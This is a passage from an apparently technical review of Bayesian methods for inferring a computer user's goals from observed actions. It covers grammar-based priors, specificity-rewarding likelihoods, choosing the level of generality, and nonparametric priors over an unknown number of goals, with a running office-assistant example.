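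Sampling from the grammar alone worked much worse, so a grammar that can express people's goals does not by itself give a good prior over them. The learned score helps, mainly near the examples it learned from, but the builder would still have to convert it into a probability. The dataset is also biased toward goals that are easy to write as programs, because the researchers left out games that were unclear or required too much interpretation.

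The same group tested inference in a simpler setting. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) collected 394 goals for a two-dimensional game in which a player launches a ball at a chosen power and angle. One participant wanted to land the ball in a basket for ten points, with two bonus points for each box the ball broke. A yes-or-no formula for "in the basket" would rate a ten-point shot and a fourteen-point shot equally.

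There are only 100 power settings and 360 angles, so the recognizer can simulate all 36,000 shots and compute each one's score under each candidate goal. It blurs the scores slightly so that a near miss gets some credit, then assigns higher probabilities to higher-scoring shots. For each goal, it multiplies the probabilities of the shots a participant demonstrated, usually six or more, and it picks the goal with the highest product.

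With two to eight candidate goals from the same level, the recognizer chose the right one more often than chance in every test. Davidson and colleagues say it is far from perfect, and the likelihoods suggest this is because the model only weakly predicts which shot a participant will take. On goals held out from fitting, it made the participant's actual shot only about 2.4 times as probable, on average, as a uniform choice among 36,000 shots would (an average negative log-likelihood of 9.61, compared with 10.49). The model assumes that every shot aims for a high score, but participants may have missed their targets or deliberately shown a range of outcomes. The experiment also used no prior over goals, so it doesn't test whether the program language provides a useful one.

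Free text can cover goals that resist this treatment. Davidson and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. But a recognizer can't run a sentence on a trajectory, so it needs a translation before it can compute a likelihood. In the physics-game study, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote first drafts of the programs from participants' descriptions. A parser checked the grammar, and the demonstrations helped to check the meaning, because participants had scored their own shots and a correct program should give the same scores. The researchers then reviewed every translation and corrected some by hand. The study gives no error rate, and the model dates from early 2025, so it says little about how much checking a current model would need. (Language models can also propose the candidate goals themselves, which is a separate use.)

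### A likelihood that rewards specific goals

Behavior that satisfies a goal is weak evidence that the user has that goal. Suppose the user checks the invoices and then writes to the supplier, and does the same the next day. "Write" fits both days, but so do "check or write", "check and write" and "check then write". If a recognizer gave every satisfied goal a likelihood of one, the posterior would rank these goals in the same order as the prior. A prior that favors short expressions would therefore rank "write" above "check then write", no matter how many days the user checked first.

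How likely an approximately rational agent is to act this way depends on which of the four goals it has. A user who only wanted to write would rarely check first, say 5 percent of the time. If either task would do, they would start with checking half the time and then usually stop, so the likelihood of this behavior is about 0.025. If they had to do both tasks in any order, they would check first half the time, and if the order mattered, they would always check first. The table uses the priors from the grammar above and covers only these four expressions.

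| Goal | Likelihood per day | Posterior if satisfaction is enough | Posterior after one day | Posterior after two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Check or write | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Check and write | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Check then write | 1 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

"Check then write" becomes more probable because it permits fewer courses of action, so it gives a higher probability to the one the user took. A goal that permits almost anything spreads its probability over many more.

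People's judgments show the same pattern. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 participants 19 diagrams of an agent visiting up to three locations over one or two days. Participants rated how likely the agent was to have each of three desires. When the agent visited A and then C, participants favored "A then C" over "A and C", and more strongly when the agent took the same route on two days. The model computes likelihoods by assuming that the agent acts efficiently. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a version that gave every satisfied desire a likelihood of one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.009 to 0.18, so the advantage could be very small. Participants also rated only the three desires that the model ranked highest, so the test could not reveal explanations that the model had missed.

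A likelihood can favor more specific goals without using a planner. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, consider formulas that join three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the agent must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks with a required order. The clauses of a formula with N clauses can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, and only one combination makes them all true. If all combinations are treated as equally probable, each demonstration that satisfies the formula multiplies its weight by 2ᴺ, so an extra clause doubles this factor if the demonstration satisfies it too. If adding a clause makes a formula 43 times less probable at the start, the longer formula becomes more probable than the shorter one after six demonstrations that satisfy both, since 2⁶ is 64.

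Shah and colleagues compared this rule, which rewards extra clauses, with one that gives all satisfied formulas the same likelihood. In a simulation, an agent visited four points in a fixed order while avoiding randomly placed threats. The equal-likelihood rule favored short, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied. The rule that rewards extra clauses was better at recovering the complete specification.

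Their rule treats every clause as if it were a coin toss, though. "Never enter the server room" may have ten clauses' worth of importance to a designer, but if the user's work never takes them near the server room, obeying it is no evidence that they care. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead ask how often random actions would satisfy the specification. Let r be that probability, s the proportion of demonstrations that satisfy the specification, and n the number of demonstrations. If s is at least r, the specification's weight is approximately

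exp(n × [s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))])

and otherwise it is zero. When every demonstration succeeds, this reduces to (1/r)ⁿ. A specification that random actions always satisfy gains nothing, and one that they satisfy once in a thousand attempts gains a factor of 1,000 per demonstration. The formula also tolerates mistakes. If 90 percent of demonstrations succeed where random actions would succeed 10 percent of the time, the weight still grows by a factor of about 5.8 per demonstration.

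Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues motivate yes-or-no specifications with a grid world in which a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava. A robot that steps in water must also dry off before charging, so the task depends on where it has been. They used a standard method to learn a numerical reward from demonstrations of the simpler task of charging while avoiding lava. The reward produced safe behavior on the original map, but after they removed one charging tile, the highest-scoring route went through the lava. Under a learned specification that forbids lava, that route would fail on either map. The example shows that one learned reward was brittle, and it assumes that the learner finds the right specification.

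A follow-up paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), presents a more refined way of estimating the posterior. It runs in time polynomial in the length of an episode, whereas a naive version takes exponential time.

Rewarding specificity can also favor overly elaborate goals, such as stepping on each paving stone on the way home. The prior has to make such goals improbable, or the grammar has to exclude them. Examples of failure help rule out vague goals, because a formula that every trajectory satisfies also accepts the failures. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) extended their model to learn from such examples. Someone teaching a robot can provide them, but a recognizer that only watches an office user rarely gets any.

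### Searching the space of expressions

The simplest search lists expressions from shortest to longest, as Velez-Ginorio and colleagues did. With three locations, this is practical only for short expressions, because the office grammar has 486 expressions with three basic goals, 10,935 with four and 275,562 with five.

A template restricts the search to formulas of a useful shape. Shah and colleagues' template only requires choosing which conditions must always hold, which subtasks to include and how to order them. They tested it on people setting a table with up to eight pieces while keeping their wrists away from a centerpiece. If the pieces can form any number of separate ordered chains, the template allows about 202 million formulas. They searched these by drawing 10,000 samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to the current hypothesis and accepts or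 rejects it. In simulations, this took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

An earlier program that examines short formulas before longer ones took 33 minutes with a limit of three clauses, which is too few to capture the task. With a limit of five, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older program, because it also had to work out the basic conditions that Shah and colleagues had supplied.

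In a grammar without a template, a proposed change can regenerate part of an expression. The program picks one part at random, deletes it and generates a replacement from the grammar. From "check and write" it might delete "write" and generate "write then pay", giving "check and (write then pay)". It accepts the new expression with probability

min(1, L′n / (Ln′))

where L and L′ are the likelihoods of the old and new expressions, and n and n′ are the numbers of parts it could have picked in each. Here n is 3 and n′ is 5, because the whole expression also counts as a part. The prior doesn't appear in the formula because the grammar already proposes shorter replacements more often. If the program runs for long enough, it visits each expression in proportion to its posterior probability.

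The program may need to run for a very long time. For example, to get from "check and write" to "check then write", it has to pick the whole expression, with probability one third, and then regenerate exactly the right replacement, with probability 0.0054. That takes about 550 attempts on average, even though the two expressions differ by one word. Adding a move that changes only the connective makes this step easy.

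Davidson and colleagues used an evolutionary search to generate their games. The search divides programs into categories and keeps the highest-scoring program so far in each. At every step it alters a stored program or combines parts of two, then keeps the result if it fills an empty category or scores higher than the program already there. This produces a varied set of candidates, but how often the search finds a program does not indicate how probable that program is. A goal recognizer that used this method would still have to score each candidate against the observed actions.

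### Synonyms and the choice of primitives

"Check and write" means the same as "write and check", but the grammar produces them separately and gives each a prior of 0.0054. The table above includes only one of them. Counting both doubles the probability of the unordered goal, which then ties with "check then write" after the first day. After the second day, the ordered goal leads by two to one instead of four to one. The problem is worse for longer expressions, because the office grammar can join four different goals with "and" in 120 equivalent ways. A recognizer that returns the most probable expression may therefore overlook a more probable goal whose probability is split among many expressions.

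Shah and colleagues' template avoids this duplication by treating a formula as a set of clauses, so their order makes no difference. Another remedy is to run the expressions on a sample of trajectories and merge those that always agree. If the sample is too small, this can merge expressions that have different meanings. For example, "always check before paying" and "always check before paying more than 10,000 euros" agree on every trajectory in which all payments exceed 10,000 euros.

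The prior also depends on the primitives, the basic terms and connectives that the builder starts with. "Check then write" takes three symbols in the office grammar. In temporal logic, which has no "then", it becomes "eventually written and ((not written) until checked)", which takes seven. If each symbol makes an expression five times less probable, the same goal is 625 times less probable in temporal logic. If each observation doubles the goal's odds, temporal logic needs ten more observations to make up the difference. Adding a primitive "audit" that means "check then write" would reduce the goal to a single symbol. With enough evidence these differences stop mattering, but an office assistant may have to act after two or three observations.

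Shah and colleagues' experiments show how much the allowed structures matter. They tried three priors over the order of subtasks: one sequence containing all of them, several separate sequences, and branching trees. In a second simulation, the agent had to visit three of five points in a fixed order and could visit the other two at any time. The single-sequence prior could not represent this task. With the other two priors, the true formula was among the top five candidates after ten or more demonstrations.

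On the table-setting task, the prior over separate sequences found the correct specification in every case, but the prior over trees added constraints. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its best formula required placing the fork before the spoon, an order people had happened to follow in all but four. A robot that learned this rule would still set the table correctly, but a recognizer might conclude that someone who placed the spoon first was not setting the table.

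Velez-Ginorio and colleagues use "and", "or" and "then" as connectives without claiming that these are the ones people use to interpret one another. They expect that "if", "any" and "not" also play a part, and that each connective may need its own prior. The basic terms need weights too, because a grammar that treats all objects alike makes stacking balls as probable as stacking blocks. In the bedroom study, participants threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. Someone building a model can estimate the weights from records of past goals. Without records, they can at least write the same few goals in two grammars and see how much the posteriors differ.

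## Choosing how general the inferred goal should be

A grammar can describe the office user's goal precisely but at an unhelpful level of generality. The user filters the invoices to find an overcharge, so that they can recover some money and use it to keep the business solvent. A recognizer could correctly name any of these ends as the goal.

Bayes' rule requires candidates that exclude one another, but one person can want all four of these goals at once. We can make them exclusive by defining each candidate as the most general goal guiding the user's choices, the one they would pursue by another method if the current method failed. For example, someone who only wants the filtered list, perhaps because a colleague asked for it, stops once they have it, while someone who wants the money back continues.

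### When two levels predict the same actions

Write E for an end, m for a means of reaching it, and O for the observed actions. If the actions depend on the end only through the means, then

P(O | E) = Σ P(m | E) × P(O | m)

where the sum runs over the possible means. Two ends that lead the user to choose the same means therefore have the same likelihood. Suppose that all four kinds of user start with one supplier's invoices, and that each would open and filter them with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies every prior by 0.5 and then divides by a total of 0.5, so the posteriors equal the priors. Watching the user filter April and May in the same way changes nothing.

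Now the list shows that the supplier billed one delivery twice. According to a notice, the supplier no longer gives refunds, so the user can't get the money back in the obvious way. The table gives made-up likelihoods for two things the user might do next.

| Highest end guiding the user | Before and after filtering | Asks the bank to reverse the payment | Posterior | Chases customers with overdue bills instead | Posterior |
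|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the filtered list | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Find any overcharge | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Recover the money | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Keep the business solvent | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Going to the bank is a second way to recover the same money, so it favors recovering it as the goal. Chasing other customers brings in cash but does nothing about the overcharge, so it makes solvency the most probable goal, even though solvency had the lowest prior.

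The equal likelihoods depend on the assumption that every user starts with the invoices. Someone worried about solvency could also ask for a loan or cut spending. If such a person would start with this supplier's invoices only one time in ten, the first actions have a likelihood of 0.05 under the solvency goal, and that goal's posterior falls from 0.10 to about 0.01 before anything goes wrong. General goals often lose probability this way because many means can serve them. A builder should therefore decide whether a candidate is a goal alone or a goal together with a plan, and set the priors to match.

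### How people choose a level

According to action identification theory, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s, people can describe any action in many ways, from how they do it to why they do it. In *Levels of Personal Agency*, Vallacher and Wegner (1989) used a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form to study how individuals differ in the descriptions they prefer. It asks, for example, whether "making a list" is better described as getting organized or as writing things down. Some people tend to prefer the same kind of description, how or why, across many different actions.

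Rewards, competition and an audience also draw people's attention to the purpose of an action, while difficulty draws it to the mechanics. In *The Emergence of Action* (1984), Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues gave some participants an unwieldy cup to drink coffee from, and these participants described what they were doing in more mechanical terms than people with ordinary cups did. The theory also predicts that people sometimes discover a new meaning in what they are doing and then continue the action as they now understand it. An office user who is tidying the invoices may notice the double charge and only then want a refund. No one could have inferred that goal from the first clicks, because the user did not have it yet.

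These studies concern people's descriptions of their own actions. An observer has to infer the goal from what the person does. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024), two annotators looked at 50 recorded sessions on websites and 50 on Android phones and wrote down the most likely goal of each. The recordings came from datasets in which someone had carried out a known task, so the researchers could compare the guesses with the real task.

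To compare two task descriptions, they say that task A satisfies task B if every reasonable way of completing A also completes B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies buying a ticket to Edinburgh, but buying just any ticket there doesn't satisfy buying the earliest one. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one does.

| Descriptions compared | Match | Partial match | No match |
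|---|---|---|---|
| Website: annotator and real task | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Website: the two annotators | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Android: annotator and real task | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Android: the two annotators | 94% | 4% | 2% |

On Android, the annotators agreed with each other far more often than with the real task, so their agreement is poor evidence that they had found the right level of generality. Many of the mismatches involved tasks that were already complete. For example, if the task was to turn on WiFi and WiFi was already on, the recording showed someone looking at the settings, so annotators inferred a goal such as "Show WiFi settings".

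In one website session, a user booked the only truck with 12-inch wheels, which was also the cheapest truck. The real task specified the wheels, but both annotators wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. The user's actions fit both goals equally well, so the annotators relied on their prior and chose the constraint that seemed more natural.

The language models also misjudged how general the goal should be. GPT-4 Turbo often gave goals that were too abstract, while Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to include more detail than the real task had. Their full-match rates on websites, 44 and 58 percent, date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

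The satisfaction test orders goals by how many constraints they contain, not by whether one is a means to another. Filtering the invoices doesn't guarantee that the user recovers the money, and the user could recover it without filtering anything. Neither goal satisfies the other, so the test would count them as a complete mismatch even though one serves the other. Berkovitch and colleagues also assume that the user achieved the goal in every session, and they excluded sessions where the user did not. Excluding those sessions makes the scoring cleaner but removes many of the blocked routes that could separate the levels.

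### Where studies of interface logs set the level

Most later work on inferring intent from computer use fixes the level of generality before inference starts. At the specific end, *GUITrans2Act* (2026) describes the operation that connects one phone screen to the next. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) has a language model read a session backward, because later outcomes help explain earlier clicks. The prompt instructs the model to "prefer the immediate operation over the broader task objective." A separate step groups the operations into longer activities.

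*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) bases the goal's level of generality on what someone would need to know to repeat the session. A traveler may have picked a flight for its price or its departure time, but anyone repeating the booking needs only the flight. The system first summarizes each step and then combines the summaries. The summarizing model kept including guesses about motives, so the researchers gave it a separate field for them, called "speculative intent", and deleted that field's contents. When they used free-form summaries instead, the system's score on websites fell from 0.752 to 0.731. (The score combines the share of predicted facts that are right with the share of true facts that the system finds.) The drop is small, given that repeated scoring of the same output has a standard deviation of 0.016.

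The choice of labels made a larger difference. On a sample of 100 Android sessions, the system scored 0.596 against the original task descriptions and 0.701 against descriptions that experts wrote after viewing the sessions. Some of the original descriptions were impossible to recover. For example, if the task was to delete all emails from a certain sender and there were none, the session contains no deletion. But the experts were observers too, so a system can score higher against their descriptions by making the guesses that observers make. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the human match rates of 80 and 76 percent as a practical ceiling. Matching a second observer would be the wrong target, because both observers can miss the user's reason, as they did in the truck example.

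*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) got closer to the user's own purpose by asking 54 novices to think aloud while they worked in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. A language model drafted a label for the user's immediate goal from the narration, and the researchers kept 89 percent of the resulting items after review. That is the share of drafts they found acceptable, which is an easier standard to meet than agreement between people labeling independently. The tested models saw only the screen and chose among four possible goals. The best of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 71 percent of the time. Narration is good evidence for goals like "align these objects", but people rarely mention why they want the slide.

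A recognizer can also keep several levels at once. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels each session with input operations, what those operations do in the interface, the method the user is following, and the goal. A blind user with a screen reader may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user points at. Blind and sighted users differed sharply at the lowest level but largely used the same methods, so whether two people appear to be doing the same thing depends on the level. The automatic labels agreed with manual ones for 77 to 87 percent of 2,342 actions, depending on the type of label. Most errors in labeling methods came from disagreement about where one method ended and the next began.

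*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that uses screenshots to infer a person's operations, actions, activities and, at the most general level, "strivings", the pursuits a person keeps returning to across different parts of life. Over several days, one of the researchers watched classical music, ordered food, looked up health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo grouped these under managing homesickness and cultural identity, but someone who simply liked classical music and takeout could have behaved the same way.

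Sapkota and colleagues accept that more data cannot always settle such questions. Someone researching a move to another city may be building a stable home for a growing family, or leaving a place where they no longer feel they belong. Tempo therefore has users describe themselves at the start and lets them edit its conclusions. After a week, 14 participants rated the accuracy of the inferred strivings at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3. This is encouraging, but people may accept a broad, sympathetic account of themselves that would not predict what they do next. A stricter test would check whether the inferred striving predicts what someone does when a plan falls through.

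### Inferring the goal and the subgoals together

Hierarchical models infer goals at several levels jointly instead of committing to one. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), an agent travels to a destination through a sequence of subgoals. The prior over sequences is nonparametric, meaning the builder doesn't fix the number of possible sequences in advance. The model scores each combination of a destination and a sequence by inverse planning. From part of a journey, it infers where the agent is going and which subgoals remain, then tries to help with some of them.

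Leaving out subgoals can also make it harder to infer the final goal correctly. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to reach a target Wikipedia article by clicking links. A player looking for an article on a type of violin might first go to a broad article on music. A model that plans one click at a time may treat that as a wasted step, while a hierarchical model can treat it as an efficient route to a useful intermediate page. Including the hierarchy greatly improved predictions of the players' targets, and the hierarchical model did better than the non-hierarchical one even with only weak prior knowledge of the available subplans. Cundy and Filan say that scaling the model to more realistic settings remains difficult.

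Both models still require candidate goals at each level, and neither can distinguish between two final goals that require exactly the same subgoals. However, they do preserve uncertainty about the goal until the assistant has to act.

### Letting the help decide the level

An assistant can choose the level by asking what difference the answer would make. Let U(a, g) be the value of giving help a to a user whose goal is g. The assistant should choose the help that maximizes

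Σ P(g | O) × U(a, g)

where the sum runs over the possible goals. If one kind of help is best for every goal that is still plausible, the assistant doesn't need to know which goal is right. The resulting rule is to infer at the lowest level that settles what to do next, and to go higher only when the levels recommend different help. When the user has just filtered the invoices, highlighting duplicate charges is useful or harmless at all four levels, so speculating about the firm's finances would add nothing.

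*GUIDE* offers some evidence that inferring a low-level goal is often enough. When given a description of the user's current state, such as exploring or frustrated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right kind of help from four options 62 percent of the time. Adding the user's immediate goal raised this to 83 percent. But adding the goal barely improved the model's judgment of whether the user needed help, from 58.6 to 59.4 percent. The gain in choosing the kind of help may be inflated, because the labels for goals and for help came from the same narration, so the goal could have revealed part of the answer.

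Inferring only a specific goal fails when the user's plan can no longer succeed. Suppose the user has missed the notice about refunds and is writing to ask the supplier for a refund. An assistant that infers only "send this email" will polish and send it, and the user will wait for money that isn't coming. An assistant that infers the more general goal of getting the money back will recommend a bank dispute. Suppose a finished email is worth 5 to someone who wants a written record and nothing to someone who wants the money, while a completed dispute form is worth 10 to the second person and nothing to the first. Preparing the form is then better if the probability that the user wants the money exceeds one third.

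To apply the rule here, the recognizer has to infer the goal from a plan that is going wrong. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a recognizer built for this purpose. It models agents that plan only part of the way ahead and can run into dead ends. It inferred goals accurately from behavior that included failures and backtracking, and did better than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring what an agent values from its actions.

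Inferring a more general goal causes trouble when the user had a reason for choosing a slower method. Suppose a user is halfway through an email asking a supplier for a refund. The supplier does give refunds, but a bank dispute would be quicker. An assistant that infers the goal "recover the money" might discard the email and file the dispute. The user may have wanted to stay on good terms with the supplier, in which case the assistant has damaged that relationship to save them a few days.

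A low likelihood can warn of this mistake. If only the money mattered and the email had a utility two units lower than the dispute, a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 2 would choose the email with probability 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or about 0.018. Such an improbable choice suggests that either "recover the money" is not the whole goal or the user doesn't know about bank disputes. Mentioning disputes beside the unfinished email, or asking a short clarifying question, helps in either case and leaves the choice with the user. Filing the dispute helps only if the user didn't know about that option.

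So an assistant should replace the user's method with a better one for some higher goal only if that goal explains why the user chose the original method. Yang and colleagues describe users who move an element around a design several times and then put it back where it was. An agent that aimed only for the finished design would skip those moves as redundant, even though users make them to find out which position they prefer.

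The truck booking shows how the condition can fail. If that truck became unavailable, an assistant that had inferred "book the cheapest truck" would switch to the next cheapest, which has the wrong wheels. The inferred goal explains the original choice, so the condition doesn't reveal the mistake. The assistant would have to show the user the replacement before booking it.

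## Setting a prior when the number of goals is unknown

Suppose the office assistant keeps a record of its user's actions for a month. The user worked on the tax return, stopped to deal with a supplier dispute, went back to the tax return and at some point did a little budgeting. Nobody told the assistant how many goals the user had or which actions served which goal.

Bayesian nonparametric models let a builder infer goals without first guessing how many there are. They assign a prior probability to every way of dividing the record into groups, with any number of groups. If the builder instead fixed the number of goals at five, the assistant would have to split some goals for a user who had three and merge some for a user who had eight.

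### The Chinese restaurant process

The usual prior of this kind is the Chinese restaurant process, which Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, explain with customers entering a restaurant that has infinitely many tables. Each customer tends to sit where many others already sit, but sometimes starts a new table. Here the customers are actions and the tables are goals. If n earlier actions include nₖ that served goal k, the next action serves

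- goal k with probability nₖ / (n + α);
- a new goal with probability α / (n + α).

The concentration parameter α is a positive number that sets how likely new goals are to appear. In an example with α = 1, five of nine earlier actions served the tax return, three served the dispute and one served the budget. The next action then serves the tax return with probability 0.5, the dispute with probability 0.3, the budget with probability 0.1 and a new goal with probability 0.1.

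As the record gets longer, new goals become rarer. With α = 1, the chance of a new goal is 1 at the first action, 1/2 at the second and 1/100 at the hundredth. The expected number of goals after 100 actions is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. It rises to only 7.5 after 1,000 actions and 9.8 after 10,000. Gershman and Blei approximate this growth as α times the natural logarithm of the number of actions.

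Logarithmic growth in the number of goals may be too slow for someone whose work keeps changing. A variant called the Pitman–Yor process subtracts a fixed discount from each existing goal's count and adds the total to the new goal's weight. With a discount of 0.5, the chance of a new goal in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The expected number of goals is then about 21 after 100 actions and 224 after 10,000.

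### Splitting a demonstration into subgoals

Most early methods of inverse reinforcement learning used one reward function, a numerical score for situations, to explain everything the agent did. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) instead divides the behavior into groups and gives each group a reward that is positive in one state, the group's subgoal, and zero everywhere else. Within each group, the agent is Boltzmann-rational with respect to that group's subgoal.

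There are far too many possible divisions to score them all, so Michini and How used Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed.

1. For each state the demonstrator visited, work out the best way to reach it from everywhere else.
2. Put all the actions in one group and draw a visited state as its subgoal.
3. Redraw each group's subgoal. A state's probability is proportional to its prior times the product of the likelihoods of the group's actions. (The paper's formula for this step has a sum, but its model implies a product.)
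4. Take each action out of its group and redraw the group it belongs to. A group's probability is proportional to its restaurant probability times the likelihood of the action under its subgoal.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, discard the early samples and keep the division and subgoals that occur most often.

The office record can illustrate step 4. Suppose any new goal is equally likely to be one of 20 goals, including arranging a trip. The likelihood of an action for a new group is then the average of its likelihoods under those 20 goals. Someone arranging a trip opens a flight-booking page with probability 0.5, and someone with any of the other 19 goals does so with probability 0.001, so the average is about 0.026. The table compares this action with emailing a supplier, using made-up likelihoods.

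| Group | Restaurant probability | Likelihood of emailing a supplier | Posterior | Likelihood of opening the booking page | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Supplier dispute | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Budget | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| New goal | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.74 |

Michini and How tested the method on a 400-square grid with simulated demonstrators that acted optimally. In one test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn, and the algorithm found all three within 100 iterations, although it remained unclear which subgoal some ambiguous actions served. In another, the demonstrator visited four subgoals in a loop that ended where it began. The new method found all four, but three older methods failed because a single reward for each square cannot represent the goal of leaving a square and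 later returning to it.

It also does more of its computation in advance. Solving the planning problems beforehand took 15.3 seconds, compared with about half a second of preparation for the older methods, but each iteration then took 0.21 seconds instead of 1.2 to 3.3 seconds. The number of planning problems depends on how many states the demonstrator visited, not on the size of the world.

That saving comes from assuming that every subgoal is a state the demonstrator reached. The assumption is reasonable for a finished recording but poor for an assistant that needs to infer the user's goal before the user reaches it.

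### Grouping whole sessions and journeys

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) applies the same prior to whole trajectories. Each trajectory has one reward function, but different trajectories may come from different people, and the number of people is unknown. Each reward function is a set of weights on features defined by the builder, such as colliding with another car. The weights for a new group of trajectories come from a normal or uniform distribution.

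Choi and Kim used a highway simulation with three artificial drivers that preferred different lanes and speeds, including one that liked collisions. The learner received three 40-step trajectories from each driver. They measured how much value, by its own true reward, a driver would lose by acting on the learned reward. Over ten sets of data, the average loss was 0.35 or 0.36, depending on the distribution of weights, and the method found an average of 3.3 or 3.1 groups. Learning from each trajectory separately gave a loss of 0.52.

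Choi and Kim tested an older clustering method that needs a maximum number of groups. With the maximum set to three, the correct number, it found only 2.2 groups on average and its loss was 4.53. With a maximum of six, its loss fell to 0.89. The older method tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so some of the new method's advantage probably came from better search rather than from leaving the number of groups open.

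Choi and Kim also recorded four people playing a *Mario Bros.* game in different styles, three times each. The method grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's, which Choi and Kim count as its only mistake. But it also split the enemy hunter's games between two groups, so it found five styles for four players. Whether that split is an error depends on how different two games must be to count as having different goals.

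*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, by Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, tested whether people divide behavior in a similar way. Twenty-nine participants watched workers carry items through a warehouse. For each of 22 jobs, they saw eight paths, then judged how many item lists the job had and what was on each list. Workers could also pick up extra items that were on their way, so passing an item was weak evidence that it was on a list, while a detour for it was strong evidence.

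The model assigns each path to an item list using the Chinese restaurant process. Its predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.973. A version that interpreted each path separately reached 0.644, because it missed the evidence that several paths shared. Two simpler heuristics reached 0.495 and 0.267. When all eight paths detoured to pass item 5, people and the full model inferred a single list containing only that item, while the other models inferred extra lists. Most possible lists were probably implausible on any given job, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but this was equally true for the competing models.

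Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper that learned the lists from past paths and fetched one item for a worker. After seeing only a few paths, it scored almost as well as a helper that knew the lists from the start. The simulated workers planned perfectly, so human coworkers would be a harder test.

### How much α matters

Gershman and Blei give the prior probability of a complete division. If N actions fall into K groups of sizes N₁ to Nₖ, the probability is

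αᴷ × (N₁ − 1)! × … × (Nₖ − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + N − 1)]

Because of the factor αᴷ, making α ten times larger multiplies the odds of having one more goal by ten. The table shows the effect on the expected number of goals and on the booking-page example.

| α | Expected goals after 100 actions | Probability that the booking page serves a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.74 |
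| 10 | 24.4 | 0.97 |

The choice of α soon matters less as more actions are observed. If the user then compares hotels, and the likelihoods are the same as for the booking page, the probability that both actions serve one new goal is about 0.90 even with α = 0.1. The choice matters most when a goal has produced only one or two actions, which is unfortunately when an assistant would most like to detect it.

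Nakahashi and colleagues set α to 0.015. For eight paths, that gives a prior probability of about 0.96 that there is only one item list, whereas α = 1 would give 0.125. Such a strong preference for a single list worked in the warehouse because the evidence from eight paths and a few detours could outweigh this preference. The same α would be a strange choice for a month of office work, which probably involves many goals.

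A builder can also put a prior on α and infer it along with the other unknowns, as Gershman and Blei suggest. This works best with a long record or records from many users. With only ten actions from a new user, the estimate of α depends mostly on its prior.

The rationality parameter β also affects the number of goals inferred. A high β means assuming that the agent is nearly perfect, so every wrong turn has to be explained by a new subgoal. With a low β, real changes of goal can be explained as noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) points out that in Michini and How's model, doubling the reward at a subgoal has the same effect as doubling β, although the task is no easier. The paper removes this effect by rescaling the values of the available actions so that the worst is always 0 and the best is always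 1.

### When the order of actions matters

The prior probability of a complete division depends on the number and sizes of the groups but not on the order of the actions, a property statisticians call exchangeability. With α = 1, three actions on the tax return followed by three on the dispute have a prior probability of 1/180. Alternating between the two after every action has the same probability, although people usually stay with one task for a while.

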